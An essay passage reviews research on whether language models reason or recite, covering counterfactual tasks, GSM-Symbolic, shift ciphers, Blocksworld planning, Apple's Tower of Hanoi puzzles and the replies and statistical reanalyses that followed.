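Researchers can know the true state at every step when a network is trained only on Othello games or taxi routes. That is rarely possible with a chatbot, but Vafa, Chen and colleagues managed it with puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. The researchers then asked it whether further statements were possible after two different sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements open. Its compression score was only 0.21, because it often called a statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after the other.

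*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced sums in language models to individual neurons. Each neuron acts as a rule of thumb, responding to a simple pattern by making certain answers more likely. One, for example, raises the probability of results from 4 to 6 and of the digits 005. No single neuron does the addition, but together they usually make the right answer the most probable.

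*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

This method is a shortcut compared with carrying digits, but it gives the exact answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five. That requirement gets harder to meet as numbers grow. For a ten-digit sum, the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion. A model that relied only on these two paths should therefore get the last digit of a long sum right and the digits before it wrong.

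The same researchers also studied rhyme by giving Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Claude ended the second line with "rabbit", which was already active in the model as a possible ending before it began writing that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Such planning is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model considers only the next word. But these are case studies, and the researchers wrote that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

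A shortcut usually serves one purpose, so it matters whether different tasks use the same representation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched Claude for concepts it is ready to put into words. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that their method measures the average effect of each internal activation on later output across many contexts. Once "France" is active among these representations, Claude can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent. When Gurnee and colleagues blocked the whole set of representations, Claude could still chat fluently and recall simple facts but lost its more complex abilities.

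This is good evidence against the claim that the model is a collection of entirely separate rules, because many tasks use the same representation. But the blocked model's fluency shows that much of what a chatbot does requires no such shared concepts, which is closer to the critics' view. A reusable concept of France is also only one part of a world model, which would need to represent what follows if, for example, France changed its currency.

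### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for incoherence in answers instead of activations. A Potemkin, in their sense, occurs when a model answers the questions that would normally show a person understands a concept, such as a request to define it, but fails to apply the concept. A model might explain correctly that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates two rhymes, then complete a verse with a line that doesn't rhyme. The basic measure is

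Potemkin rate = wrong applications ÷ all applications tested after a correct definition.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe such failures as pervasive and argue that they undermine benchmarks designed for people. Their argument about benchmarks is sound. Examiners can test a few points and infer that a person understands the rest, because people who get those points right tend to understand the others. Nobody has shown that this holds for language models.

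The rate itself is harder to interpret because it depends on how difficult the applications are and how often a guess would be right. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions has a rate of 50 per cent, while one that has to write a poem can fail in many more ways. People can also define a sonnet and write a bad one, so the model's rate should be compared with that of people who gave equally good definitions. A high rate also does not show that the model lacks the concept. The taxi model trained on random walks had a faithful map and still made illegal turns, and a chatbot could similarly have a usable concept of rhyme that it fails to apply when it writes.

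### Structure that breaks

It is still an open question whether models have partial structure that fails when conditions change. Mitchell points out that "world model" has no rigorous definition, and suggests asking which questions a particular kind of model should be able to answer. For example, the taxi model trained on random walks can answer where it is and which turns are legal, but not reliably after many detours, and calling it a world model or a bag of heuristics adds nothing to that description.

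Beckmann and colleagues suggest training the taxi model on the situation where it most often gets lost, late in a route and far from the destination. This could be the basis of a test. If the training fixes only those failures, and the model fails again when a few streets are closed, critics will have a strong case that it learns each situation separately. If the model also copes with closures it has never encountered, it has a map it can use to find new routes.

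## The "Sparks" paper and the claim that GPT-4 recites

Closing a few streets changes one condition of a task the taxi model can already do. In 2023 researchers began testing chatbots in much the same way, largely in response to GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. Within days, a group at Microsoft described it in the "Sparks" paper as a possible early form of general intelligence. Critics suspected that GPT-4 was reciting its training data, but no one measured this until a few months later.

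### What "sparks" meant

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The statement defines intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Bubeck and colleagues used "general intelligence" to mean a broad range of these abilities at or above the human level.

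"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" tested an early version of GPT-4 that worked only with text. Since the model's training data might contain any standard benchmark, the researchers made up unusual questions and followed up on the answers, a method they compared to psychology and admitted was subjective and informal. The puzzle about stacking nine eggs and a laptop comes from this paper. The researchers also asked for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language that describes diagrams in code. They then removed the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did in roughly the right place. The model could also write and alter simple tunes, although nobody had trained it specifically on music.

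Bubeck and colleagues also reported many failures. GPT-4 invented facts, made mistakes in short calculations and did badly when it had to plan a text before writing it. It also couldn't keep learning from experience, which their definition of intelligence requires. "Sparks" therefore meant that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of a generally intelligent system, which is a weaker claim than saying it was one.

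### The objections of spring 2023

In Communications of the ACM, Marcus called GPT-4 amazing but also "a step backwards for science", because OpenAI had not disclosed its size, architecture or training data. Without that information, he argued, nobody could explain the model's successes or predict its failures. The objection applies to the unicorn too, since no outsider could check how many unicorns the training data contained. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the Microsoft experiments, because the version that Bubeck and colleagues used was never public. These are good reasons to give the paper's examples little weight, but they don't imply that GPT-4 would fail at any particular task.

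The complaint about coding problems was easier to test. Codeforces, a website for programming competitions, publishes new problems regularly, so some appeared before GPT-4's training data ended and others after. If the model works out its solutions, the date should make no difference among equally hard problems. Informal checks that spring found that GPT-4 did much worse on the recent ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) systematically compares performance before and after the training cutoff on Codeforces and on Project Euler, a similar site that dates from 2001. GPT-4's success rate on Codeforces fell steeply at every level of difficulty for problems published after September 2021, so the drop was not due to recent problems being harder. This is strong evidence that its scores on older problems were inflated, but it reveals little about whether GPT-4 could reason about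 a problem that was new to it.

The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull raised a more philosophical objection in *Noam Chomsky: The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), a New York Times essay published shortly before GPT-4 came out. They warned that machine learning would spread a mistaken idea of language and knowledge, and wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They argued that human thought looks for explanations and corrects errors, which gradually limits what we can rationally consider, while a program that can learn anything has no such limits.

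In his reply, *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted with surprise that even many AI experts who opposed language models were unwilling to defend the essay. According to Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn* (2025), Chomsky and his co-authors claimed that models learn "impossible" languages, with rules unlike those of any known human language, as easily as possible ones. Five computational linguists tested this by training small models on English and on distorted versions of it, some with scrambled word order. The models learned ordinary English more easily, which counts against the claim about languages, at least for models of that kind. Chomsky and his co-authors name no result that would refute their broader claim about explanation.

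### Changing one rule

*Reasoning or Reciting* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, July 2023) tested whether GPT-4 and three other chatbots had skills that carry over to unfamiliar conditions. It changed one rule in each of several tasks that the models did well. The same method still solves these counterfactual tasks, but a remembered answer is now wrong.

For example, consider 27 + 62. In everyday base ten, the answer is 89. Base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8, and one carries at nine instead of ten:

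1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 is again nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1.
3. The carried 1 goes in front, which gives 100.

Converting to base ten confirms this. 27 in base nine equals 25 in base ten, 62 equals 56, and their sum is 81, which is written as 100 in base nine. A model that answers 89 has added the numbers as if they were in base ten.

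A model might also fail because it doesn't understand the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore asked an easier control question about each changed rule, such as which number comes next in base nine, or where the knights start when they have swapped places with the bishops. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Familiar version | Changed version | Control question |
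|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Judging whether four opening chess moves are legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Working out what a Python program returns | Lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Finding the third card in the game SET | The rule for numbers is reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |
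| Placing three objects on a map | Compass directions turn by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Drawing conclusions from premises | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

The chess result is worse than it looks because half of the openings were legal, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The map result partly reflects strict scoring, which required all three objects to be in the right place. But even when objects were counted individually, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99 per cent to 36 per cent after the rotation. The control questions also rule out the simplest explanation for the arithmetic result. If GPT-4 had got each of the two columns right nine times out of ten, as it did with the control question, it would have solved about 81 per cent of the sums.

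Familiarity explains GPT-4's arithmetic results better than difficulty does. Wu and colleagues point out that the changed tasks may be harder in themselves, since sums in base nine, for instance, have slightly more digits on average than in base ten. But sums in base eight have more digits still, and without step-by-step prompting GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of those, compared with 23 per cent in base nine. Programmers use base eight, while hardly anyone uses base nine. Guitar chords followed the same pattern, with GPT-4 doing best among the altered tunings on a popular one.

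Other results in the same study are hard to explain as recitation. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy at base-nine addition rose from 39 to 88 per cent. There are 5,184 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base nine, so the examples could not have supplied the answers. The examples seem to have helped GPT-4 use a procedure it already had in some form. Models that did better on the familiar version of a task also tended to do better on the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can exist together.

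"Reasoning or Reciting?" suggests that people could do the changed tasks given enough time. That is plausible for base-nine arithmetic, but less obvious for judging chess openings from an unfamiliar starting position without a board. A fair comparison would need human scores under the same conditions.

### Changing only the answer

Changing a task's rules always leaves some doubt about whether the task has become harder. In *Embers of Autoregression* (September 2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues avoided most of that doubt by keeping the task the same and varying how probable the correct answer was as text. "Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction. They argued that a system shaped by predicting internet text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They compared this effect to human back pain, which biologists attribute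 partly to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs.

One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and moving each letter back 13 places recovers it. The steps are the same whether the message makes sense or not. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was improbable. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent.

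How common the task was also mattered. On the internet, a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

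This version of the mimicry critique is testable because McCoy and colleagues derived the direction of these effects from the training task before testing them. It makes the modest prediction that accuracy will depend on probability, and doesn't claim that models can't decode ciphers. The main gap is that McCoy and colleagues considered only pre-training and left the effects of later training for future work.

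OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, made it possible to study the effect of that later training. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, October 2024) repeated some of the tasks with a preview version of o1. The model did far better on rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words about as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 and 100 per cent). But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. That gap of 45 percentage points was wider than GPT-4's 38, so training for reasoning had raised both scores without bringing them closer together.

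OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but disclosed how many tokens it contained, which gave McCoy and colleagues a second measure of difficulty. The model used more tokens when the answer was improbable, and on acronyms it used far more for the rare version even though its accuracy hardly changed. High scores can therefore hide the effect of probability. When the researchers made an alphabetical sorting task harder by choosing only words beginning with "i", o1 again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They suggest that having a model run Python code might remove the effect, since a program shifts letters the same way whether or not they spell anything.

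### New numbers and irrelevant kiwis

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple. It drew on GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that had been public long enough to end up in training data. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. In a further set, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

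In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. Both o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87% | 79% | 22% |
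| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82% | 22% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74% | 75% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 95% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, most of them small, and found that 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. They suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesised that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. The effect of new names and numbers only weakly supports such a general claim, since GPT-4o and o1-mini did no worse on the variants. The full results also probably contain a copying error, because in five pairs of models the basic and instruction-tuned versions have identical scores on the variants, including the standard deviations. As a result, the basic Llama3-8B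 appears to improve from 61 per cent on the original questions to 75 per cent on the variants.

Whether the smaller drops mean anything depends on the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the original 100 questions as exact, but a score on so few questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For Phi-3.5-mini's 88 per cent, this is about 3.2 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 6.4 points either way, which is more than the model's drop of 5.9. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, used the paper as a case study and argued for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions. They reply that extensive statistical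 testing would add little to the main focus of their paper, which is an odd position for one that makes a claim about whether scores differ.

A more careful reanalysis appeared in May 2026. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, because the 50 variants of one question are not independent:

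log-odds of a correct answer = a (for the template) + b × variant + c × γ.

Here "variant" is 1 for a changed question and 0 for an original, so b measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. The last term adjusts for large numbers using γ, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers written as digits in the question, which is 3.4 for the 44 and 58 in the kiwi problem. Without that term, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this explained 4 of the 8 cases. Small models often make mistakes with larger numbers, but that is a weakness in arithmetic and doesn't show that a model was repeating remembered reasoning steps.

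Długosz and colleagues left out the irrelevant clauses, where the drops are far too large to be statistical noise. The dispute there is about what the clauses mean. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a March 2026 repeat of the test with GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so the repeat used 945 new ones that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. With all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. On those, the models lost 0 to 2 percentage points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero.

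The post presents this as evidence that Apple's findings no longer describe the leading models. But GPT-4o, which was in the original study, also showed no significant drop on the 117 questions. The choice of clauses therefore explains the difference better than progress in the models does. For example, a pupil who reads that some kiwis were small may reasonably wonder whether their size affects the answer.

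However, the filtering has a serious weakness, because a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous and may have removed exactly those that confuse language models. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and kept 36 per cent of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 per cent, although the drops disappeared with either selection. One removed clause said that an item had been on sale at another price last month. In the original study, o1-preview went wrong on a similar clause. The question asked what Liam should pay now, and the clause said that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The model took 10 per cent off the correct total of $291 and answered $261.90. That is a plain mistake, and a filter that discards such questions as ambiguous would hide it. People should judge the clauses, preferably before any model has attempted the questions.

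### What a partial drop means

If GPT-4 could only recite, its accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when a rule is changed. If it applied an abstract procedure equally well under any conditions, its accuracy should stay the same, provided the changed task was no harder. In most of the tests, its accuracy fell but stayed above the level of guessing.

One explanation is a mixture. Suppose a model solves a share s of the questions by a method that still works after the change, and gets the rest right only by luck, with probability g. Then

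accuracy on the changed task = s + (1 − s)g.

For sums in base nine, g is close to zero, since an early version of Claude that failed about half of the control questions got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. GPT-4 got 39 per cent right, so its s is about 39 per cent. For chess, g is 50 per cent, so GPT-4's score of 54 per cent gives an s of only about 7 per cent. By this measure, GPT-4 was close to pure recitation in chess and well away from it in arithmetic, which is one reason a single verdict on whether "it recites" is unhelpful. The value of s can also change for the same model, since 16 examples raised it to 88 per cent in base nine.

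The results of McCoy and colleagues suggest another explanation, in which a model uses one imperfect procedure for every question and expectations about likely text influence the outcome. Bayes' rule shows how this could work:

final odds = odds from the coded letters × odds from ordinary English.

Suppose the model's imperfect decoding favours the correct word over a wrong one by 20 to 1. If both words are equally common in that context, the model should choose the correct one. If the wrong word is 100 times more common there, the odds for the correct word fall to 20 to 100, and the model should choose the wrong one. It does this without recalling a stored answer, and a person reading a smudged letter uses context in the same way. But a careful person can ignore the context and decode one letter at a time, which GPT-4 often failed to do.

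As with ordinary sums, the wrong answers are more informative here than the score. A model that falls back on memory should answer 89 when asked for 27 + 62 in base nine, while a model that forgets the first carry should answer 80. With ciphers, a model that only makes mistakes in the procedure should produce misspelled words, while a model biased toward likely text should produce fluent sentences that don't match the code, like GPT-4's remark about the apocalypse.

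## Reasoning models and the claim that they imitate reasoning

To test whether a model follows a procedure, one can change a rule, or keep the rules and make the task longer. The school method of multiplication works for numbers of any length, but a model that relies on familiar patterns should fail when the numbers get long enough. On this basis, critics argued in 2023 that GPT-3 and GPT-4 match patterns up to a certain complexity and then fail. They made the same claim about reasoning models in 2025.

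### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested models on tasks whose steps depend on each other. These were long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem in which one picks numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. They drew each solution as a computation graph, in which every node is a value and arrows connect it to the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph contains these steps:

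1. 7 × 9 = 63, so one writes 3 and carries 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28.
3. Adding the carried 6 gives 34.
4. Joining 34 and 3 gives 343.

The two multiplications are independent, but the addition needs both results. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, and its width reflects how many values one has to keep track of at once. Depth and width both grow with the number of digits.

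GPT-4 got 59 per cent of multiplications right when both numbers had three digits, and almost none when the numbers were much longer. To test whether more training would help, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then got almost all unseen problems right if they were of the sizes in its training data, but failed on bigger ones. Adding written steps to the training examples didn't help with the bigger problems, and neither did training for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000.

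They concluded that the models match parts of a computation with parts they have seen before and join them up. When the further-trained GPT-3 answered correctly, the relevant parts of the graph had appeared in its training data much more often than when it was wrong. Many wrong answers also had the right first and last digits, which a model can get without doing the whole calculation. The last digit of 37 × 49 must be 3, for example, because 7 × 9 is 63.

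The evidence about training data is only a correlation, and common computations may also be easier. The failure on longer numbers is stronger evidence, because someone who has learned the method can usually handle another digit.

"Faith and Fate" also gives a mathematical argument about errors, which pile up over many steps as they do over the tokens of a long answer. With an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each step, a model gets 100 steps right 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps right 0.004 per cent of the time. For steps that feed into each other, Dziri and colleagues call the chance of an error at each step ε and add a probability c that a calculation that has gone wrong returns to the correct value. The chance s of being right after n steps then satisfies

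s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c) s(n − 1) + c,

and the upper limit approaches c/(c + ε) as n grows. If ε is 1 per cent and c is 0.1 per cent, this is about 9 per cent. They assume that c is small, because a model working from a wrong number would reach the right one only by luck.

That was a reasonable assumption for GPT-4, which mostly wrote its answers straight through, but a reasoning model can go back and correct a mistake. If c rises to 9 per cent, the limit becomes 90 per cent, and the argument no longer predicts failure. Dziri and colleagues also point out that the result applies to any good but imperfect solver. That would include a person working on paper, so the argument can't be used to distinguish imitation from reasoning.

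### Blocks with disguised names

Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, describes language models as doing approximate retrieval. On this view, a model asked for a plan produces something that resembles plans in its training data, without checking that the steps work. His group's test, *PlanBench* (2022), includes Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time until the stacks match a target. GPT-4 and an earlier model, InstructGPT-3, failed most of the Blocksworld tests.

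A version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the puzzle but renames its actions and facts. Picking up a block becomes "attack", which requires "Province" (the block has nothing on top), "Planet" (the block is on the table) and "Harmony" (the hand is empty) to be true. Afterwards "Pain" (the hand holds the block) is true. An ordinary planning program does not depend on the names, so it solves both versions equally well. A model that retrieves plans by their wording should do much worse on the disguised one.

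Early models fitted this prediction, solving at most a few per cent of the disguised problems. The new names had associations of their own, though. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reproduces a case in which a safety filter rated Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer "medium" for dangerous content and blocked it. Another version of the problems uses random strings to avoid such associations.

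*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same group, reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8 per cent with the misleading names and 37.3 per cent with random strings, where earlier models had scored zero. These problems had three to five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. On 110 harder problems, accuracy fell quickly even with the ordinary names.

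The drop from 97.8 to 37.3 per cent shows that o1-preview relied heavily on the wording of the problems. But a system that could only retrieve plans by their wording should not have solved more than a third of the problems written with random strings. Like GPT-4's partial success in base nine, the result fits neither pure recitation nor a procedure that works equally well however a problem is described.

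### Apple's four puzzles

The claim reached a much wider public in June 2025 through *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked at Apple, and several had also produced the kiwi problems. They chose four puzzles because they could make them gradually harder without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Approximate size at which reasoning models collapsed |
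|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another peg, never placing a disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival's agent unless their own is there | Roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
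| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks |

The Tower of Hanoi gets long very quickly. To move n discs, one moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, then puts the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves M therefore follows

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1,

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2ⁿ − 1. Ten discs need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767.

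Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for Claude and DeepSeek. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

The results varied with the difficulty of the puzzles. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found a solution early and went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the long working helped, and the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero.

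Most surprisingly, the reasoning models used more tokens as problems got harder, but began to use fewer near the point of collapse, though most attempts were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this to suggest a fundamental limit on how far extra computation can help such models. They also gave the models algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but the collapse still came at about the same point.

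Shojaee and colleagues argued that training data could explain why Claude did better on some puzzles than on others. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, perhaps because the web contains few examples of large River Crossing puzzles. This explanation is plausible, but they did not count examples, and the difference could also arise because the Tower of Hanoi is much more repetitive.

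### Impossible crossings and missing moves

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its strongest objection concerns the River Crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple researchers included such cases and counted every one as a failure.

Lawsen also argued that the models reached their token limit in the Tower of Hanoi. At about 10 tokens per move, fifteen discs take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit, but ten discs take only about 10,000. An earlier draft had put the largest puzzle that would fit at six or seven discs, close to where the models failed, by assuming that the models wrote out the complete list of moves again at every step. Lawsen withdrew that assumption, which raised the maximum to 12 or 13 discs. He then argued that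 models choose to stop early, citing an output posted on Twitter in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

His third argument was that models can give the solution in another form. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for fifteen discs, several models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. This is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses. Shojaee and colleagues make the same point in their revised paper and compare a model that uses tools to a student who relies on software in an integration exam. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, while listing the moves tests whether it can carry the method out.

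The revised version of "The Illusion of Thinking" leaves out towers of more than twelve discs and crossings with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the second change to a shift in the "puzzle dynamics", but the omitted crossings have no solution. They correctly point out that models already failed with three pairs. They are also right that the first mistake with ten discs typically came within about 100 moves, whereas a model that had only run out of room for its output would have made correct moves until it stopped.

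The experiment with supplied algorithms is less convincing. The models had probably seen the Tower of Hanoi algorithm many times, so supplying it added little. For Checker Jumping, the "prescribed steps" are a search that tries each possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck. A model following them still has to find the solution, and may need far more steps than the 24 in the answer.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To reduce output, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still struggled from about eight discs, so output limits do not fully explain the failures. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often moving discs back and forth without breaking a rule.

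Gemini did much better at River Crossing once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is long but simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across in 197 nearly identical crossings. Length alone clearly doesn't explain the difficulty of the hardest cases, which had only four or five pairs, a boat for three, and few sequences of moves that work.

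### How small errors look like a collapse

A sharp drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model has stopped following its method. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and each move is a chance to make a mistake. If a model gets 99.7 per cent of moves right, whatever the size of the puzzle, its chance of a perfect solution falls from 91 per cent with five discs to 5 per cent with ten.

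Real models' errors are not independent, however. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate fits the data badly. In their account, a transformer slightly misdirects its attention among many similar tokens, and these small errors build up until one pushes the output over a threshold. The accuracy a then depends on the length of the task c and two other numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When q is 2, their formula reduces to

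a = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²)).

The table applies both accounts to the Tower of Hanoi, with c as the number of moves. The last column sets r so that the two accounts agree at eight discs. The values are illustrative and not fitted to Apple's results.

| Discs | Moves | Independent errors | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 91% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 83% | 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 68% | 92% |
| 8 | 255 | 46% | 46% |
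| 9 | 511 | 22% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5% | 4% |

The last column looks like a collapse because scores go from near-perfect to near-total failure, although the method never changes. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using two Gemini models and DeepSeek R1. The formula fitted well in many cases, deviated in some and failed completely in one. They also found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for tasks like arithmetic. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, but the data are public.

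Shojaee and colleagues had considered a related objection, that the collapse comes from randomly sampling tokens. They ran R1 without randomness, and it failed slightly earlier. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but a model that always picks the most probable token can still pick a wrong one. A build-up of small errors does not explain the falling use of tokens or the early failures in River Crossing.

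If small errors cause the Tower of Hanoi failures, correcting them at each step should prevent the collapse. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that this works. The method splits a tower of twenty discs into more than a million requests for a single move, and repeats each request until one answer leads the others by k votes. Suppose a model gives the right move 99.9 per cent of the time and the same wrong move otherwise. With one vote per move, it would make about 1,000 mistakes. With a lead of three, the chance of a mistake at any step is about one in a billion, so the whole solution has a 99.9 per cent chance of being perfect.

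This procedure shows that a model's failure on tall towers need not mean it can't make the individual moves. Much of the difficulty seems to be keeping track of the position across a long text. But because people designed the procedure, it doesn't show that a model can plan a million moves by itself.

### Copying the form of reasoning

Another version of the critique is that models learn what reasoning looks like from examples of it. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that a written chain of thought works only when the problem resembles the training data. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, with worked steps such as moving each letter along the alphabet or rotating the whole string. The models did almost perfectly on problems like those in training. When the operations, the length or the format of the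 prompt changed, accuracy dropped sharply, though the written steps often still looked sensible. A little further training on the new kind of problem restored accuracy.

The main strength of this experiment is that Zhao and colleagues controlled the training data, so they know exactly what was unfamiliar to the model. Nobody outside the companies that build chatbots can know this about a chatbot. The same control is also the main limitation, because a model trained only on a few operations on letters has little from which to work out a new one. Large models are trained on explanations of thousands of procedures, and o1 could form acronyms from second letters almost perfectly although that task is rare. The experiment shows that training on worked steps can teach a model their format without teaching it a general method, but not how often this happens in a model trained on much of the web.

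Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a large model, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained it on long worked solutions and then tried damaging the examples. Training on solutions that ended in wrong answers worked almost as well as training on correct ones, while shuffling the steps did much more harm. The model may already have been able to do much of the mathematics, and learned from the examples to work at length and check itself. This is more likely than that it learned only the form of the solutions, because its answers to new problems became more accurate, which form alone would not achieve.

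### What reinforcement learning adds

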